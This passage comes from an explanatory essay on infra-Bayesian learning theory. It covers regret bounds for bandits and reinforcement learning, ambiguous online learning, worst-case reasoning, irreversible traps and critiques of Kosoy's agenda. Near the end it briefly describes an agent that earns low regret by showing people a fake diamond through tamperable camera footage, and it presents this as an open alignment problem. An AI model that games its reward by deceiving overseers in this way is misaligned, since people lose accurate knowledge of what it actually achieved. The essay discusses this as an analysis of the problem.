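The thesis also proves that some simple partial hypotheses are very hard to learn. For one family in D dimensions whose conditions are close to inequalities, such as "this average is at least 0.3", regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). When D = 21, the bound is N^0.9, so cutting the average regret tenfold could take ten billion times as many rounds.

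Appel and Kosoy drop the linear conditions and allow any class of credal sets. Their algorithm first estimates what each action will lead to, then balances earning reward against gathering information. The estimates come from a simulated prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the market's forecasts are far from what that hypothesis allows, which can't go on forever because total wealth is constant. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is at least a 99% probability that the total estimation error is at most ln(200,000), or about 12, however long the agent runs. This is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating. A further, pessimistic bettor stops the market from overestimating rewards.

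For linear bandits, their method replaces D_Z² with D_Z in the part of the bound that grows with √N. They also study agents that move between S states by choosing among A actions, over T episodes of H steps each. Regret in this setting is at most about H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without probabilities. The learner predicts a set of possible labels, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. For the machine's bits, the correct prediction is {0} at even positions and {0, 1} at odd ones. With finitely many labels, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays below a constant, is about √N, or is N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

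Ambiguity can make learning much slower. If each of 1,000 hypotheses gives exactly one label for every input, a learner can always find the true one with fewer than ten mistakes. If hypotheses can allow several labels, it may make as many as 999 mistakes. This is partly because nobody tells the learner when the set of labels it predicted was too large. If it answers {0, 1} at an even position and sees a 0, it can't tell that 1 was impossible.

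### What worst-case guarantees cost

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to handle agents with limited computing power, but so far its regret theorems mostly don't account for computation. Kosoy doesn't analyze how long the bandit algorithm takes to run. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for agents moving between states is not efficient, and leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret that grows like √T.

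Worst-case reasoning can also leave an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another. If its credal set includes a meteor strike that reduces every reward to zero, all plans have the same worst case. The agent can avoid this by putting the meteor in a separate credal set with a small prior weight and maximizing the weighted average of the two worst cases. The meteor then lowers every plan's value by the same proportion and doesn't affect the choice. But somebody has to decide which possibilities belong in the same set, and the theorems don't provide a rule for this.

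Irreversible mistakes are a further difficulty, and they matter a great deal for alignment because the worst failures may be permanent. Suppose one action leads to a permanently good state and another to a permanently bad one, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No agent can guarantee low regret in this case, because a wrong first choice is final. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats such traps as a separate unsolved problem. One idea is to begin with actions that people know to be safe and use them to discover other safe ones.

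Vinayak Pathak agrees that realizability is extremely unrealistic, but doubts that an agent always needs to simulate its environment exactly to learn about it. If approximate models often suffice, the argument that limited computing power rules out ordinary learning is weaker. But a model can predict well on average and still fail disastrously in rare cases, so approximation doesn't remove the need for something like infra-Bayesianism. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* objects that one of Kosoy's example alignment schemes still requires people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated probabilities of success. Credal sets could allow for some human error, but somebody would still have to set correct limits on that error.

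The connection to neural networks is also uncertain. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and pursues the wrong objectives, and favors building on singular learning theory. Kosoy's theorems use many of the tools of classical learning theory, although the criticism is not directed at her in particular. She thinks deep learning may already work with the kind of simplicity prior the agenda seeks. She gives this question low priority because many academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

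A reply in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* asserts that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies regret bounds and that researchers just don't yet know the right prior or the rate of learning. This may be true, but no experiment could refute it until somebody specifies the prior and the rate.

### How much weaker the assumption is

The theorems still assume that at least one hypothesis is true, but it no longer has to be complete. An ordinary hypothesis is a credal set with a single member, so the new assumption holds whenever realizability does, and in many other cases. A developer can ensure that it holds by including the set of all distributions, which is correct in every world. But in the betting game, that hypothesis guarantees only $0. The developer must therefore also assume that some true hypothesis in the class is strong enough to give a useful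 guarantee.

Kosoy leaves aside the case in which no hypothesis is true, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work there. If a single even-numbered bit were a 1, "even bits are 0" would be false and its guarantee would no longer apply. A looser rule, that each even bit has at least a 99% chance of being 0, could still be true, and would guarantee an average of 97 cents per bet instead of $1.

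A strict partial rule, such as "every even bit is 0", is easier to refute than a complete model. A single 1 at an even position refutes it, and the critic needs no theory of the odd bits. The assumption behind a theorem is harder to refute, because a critic has to show that every useful hypothesis in the class is false.

For alignment, a useful hypothesis has to be about things people care about. "If the camera shows the diamond, the diamond is in the vault" would be very useful, but it is false if anyone can tamper with the camera. Adding the condition that nobody has tampered with anything makes the hypothesis much more likely to be true, but it then helps only if the agent can tell whether anyone has tampered.

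The bandit theorems also require that the agent can calculate its reward from its own actions and observations. If the reward depends on the camera footage, an agent could have low regret while showing people a fake diamond. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists goals about things an agent can't observe as another open problem, and weakening realizability doesn't solve it.
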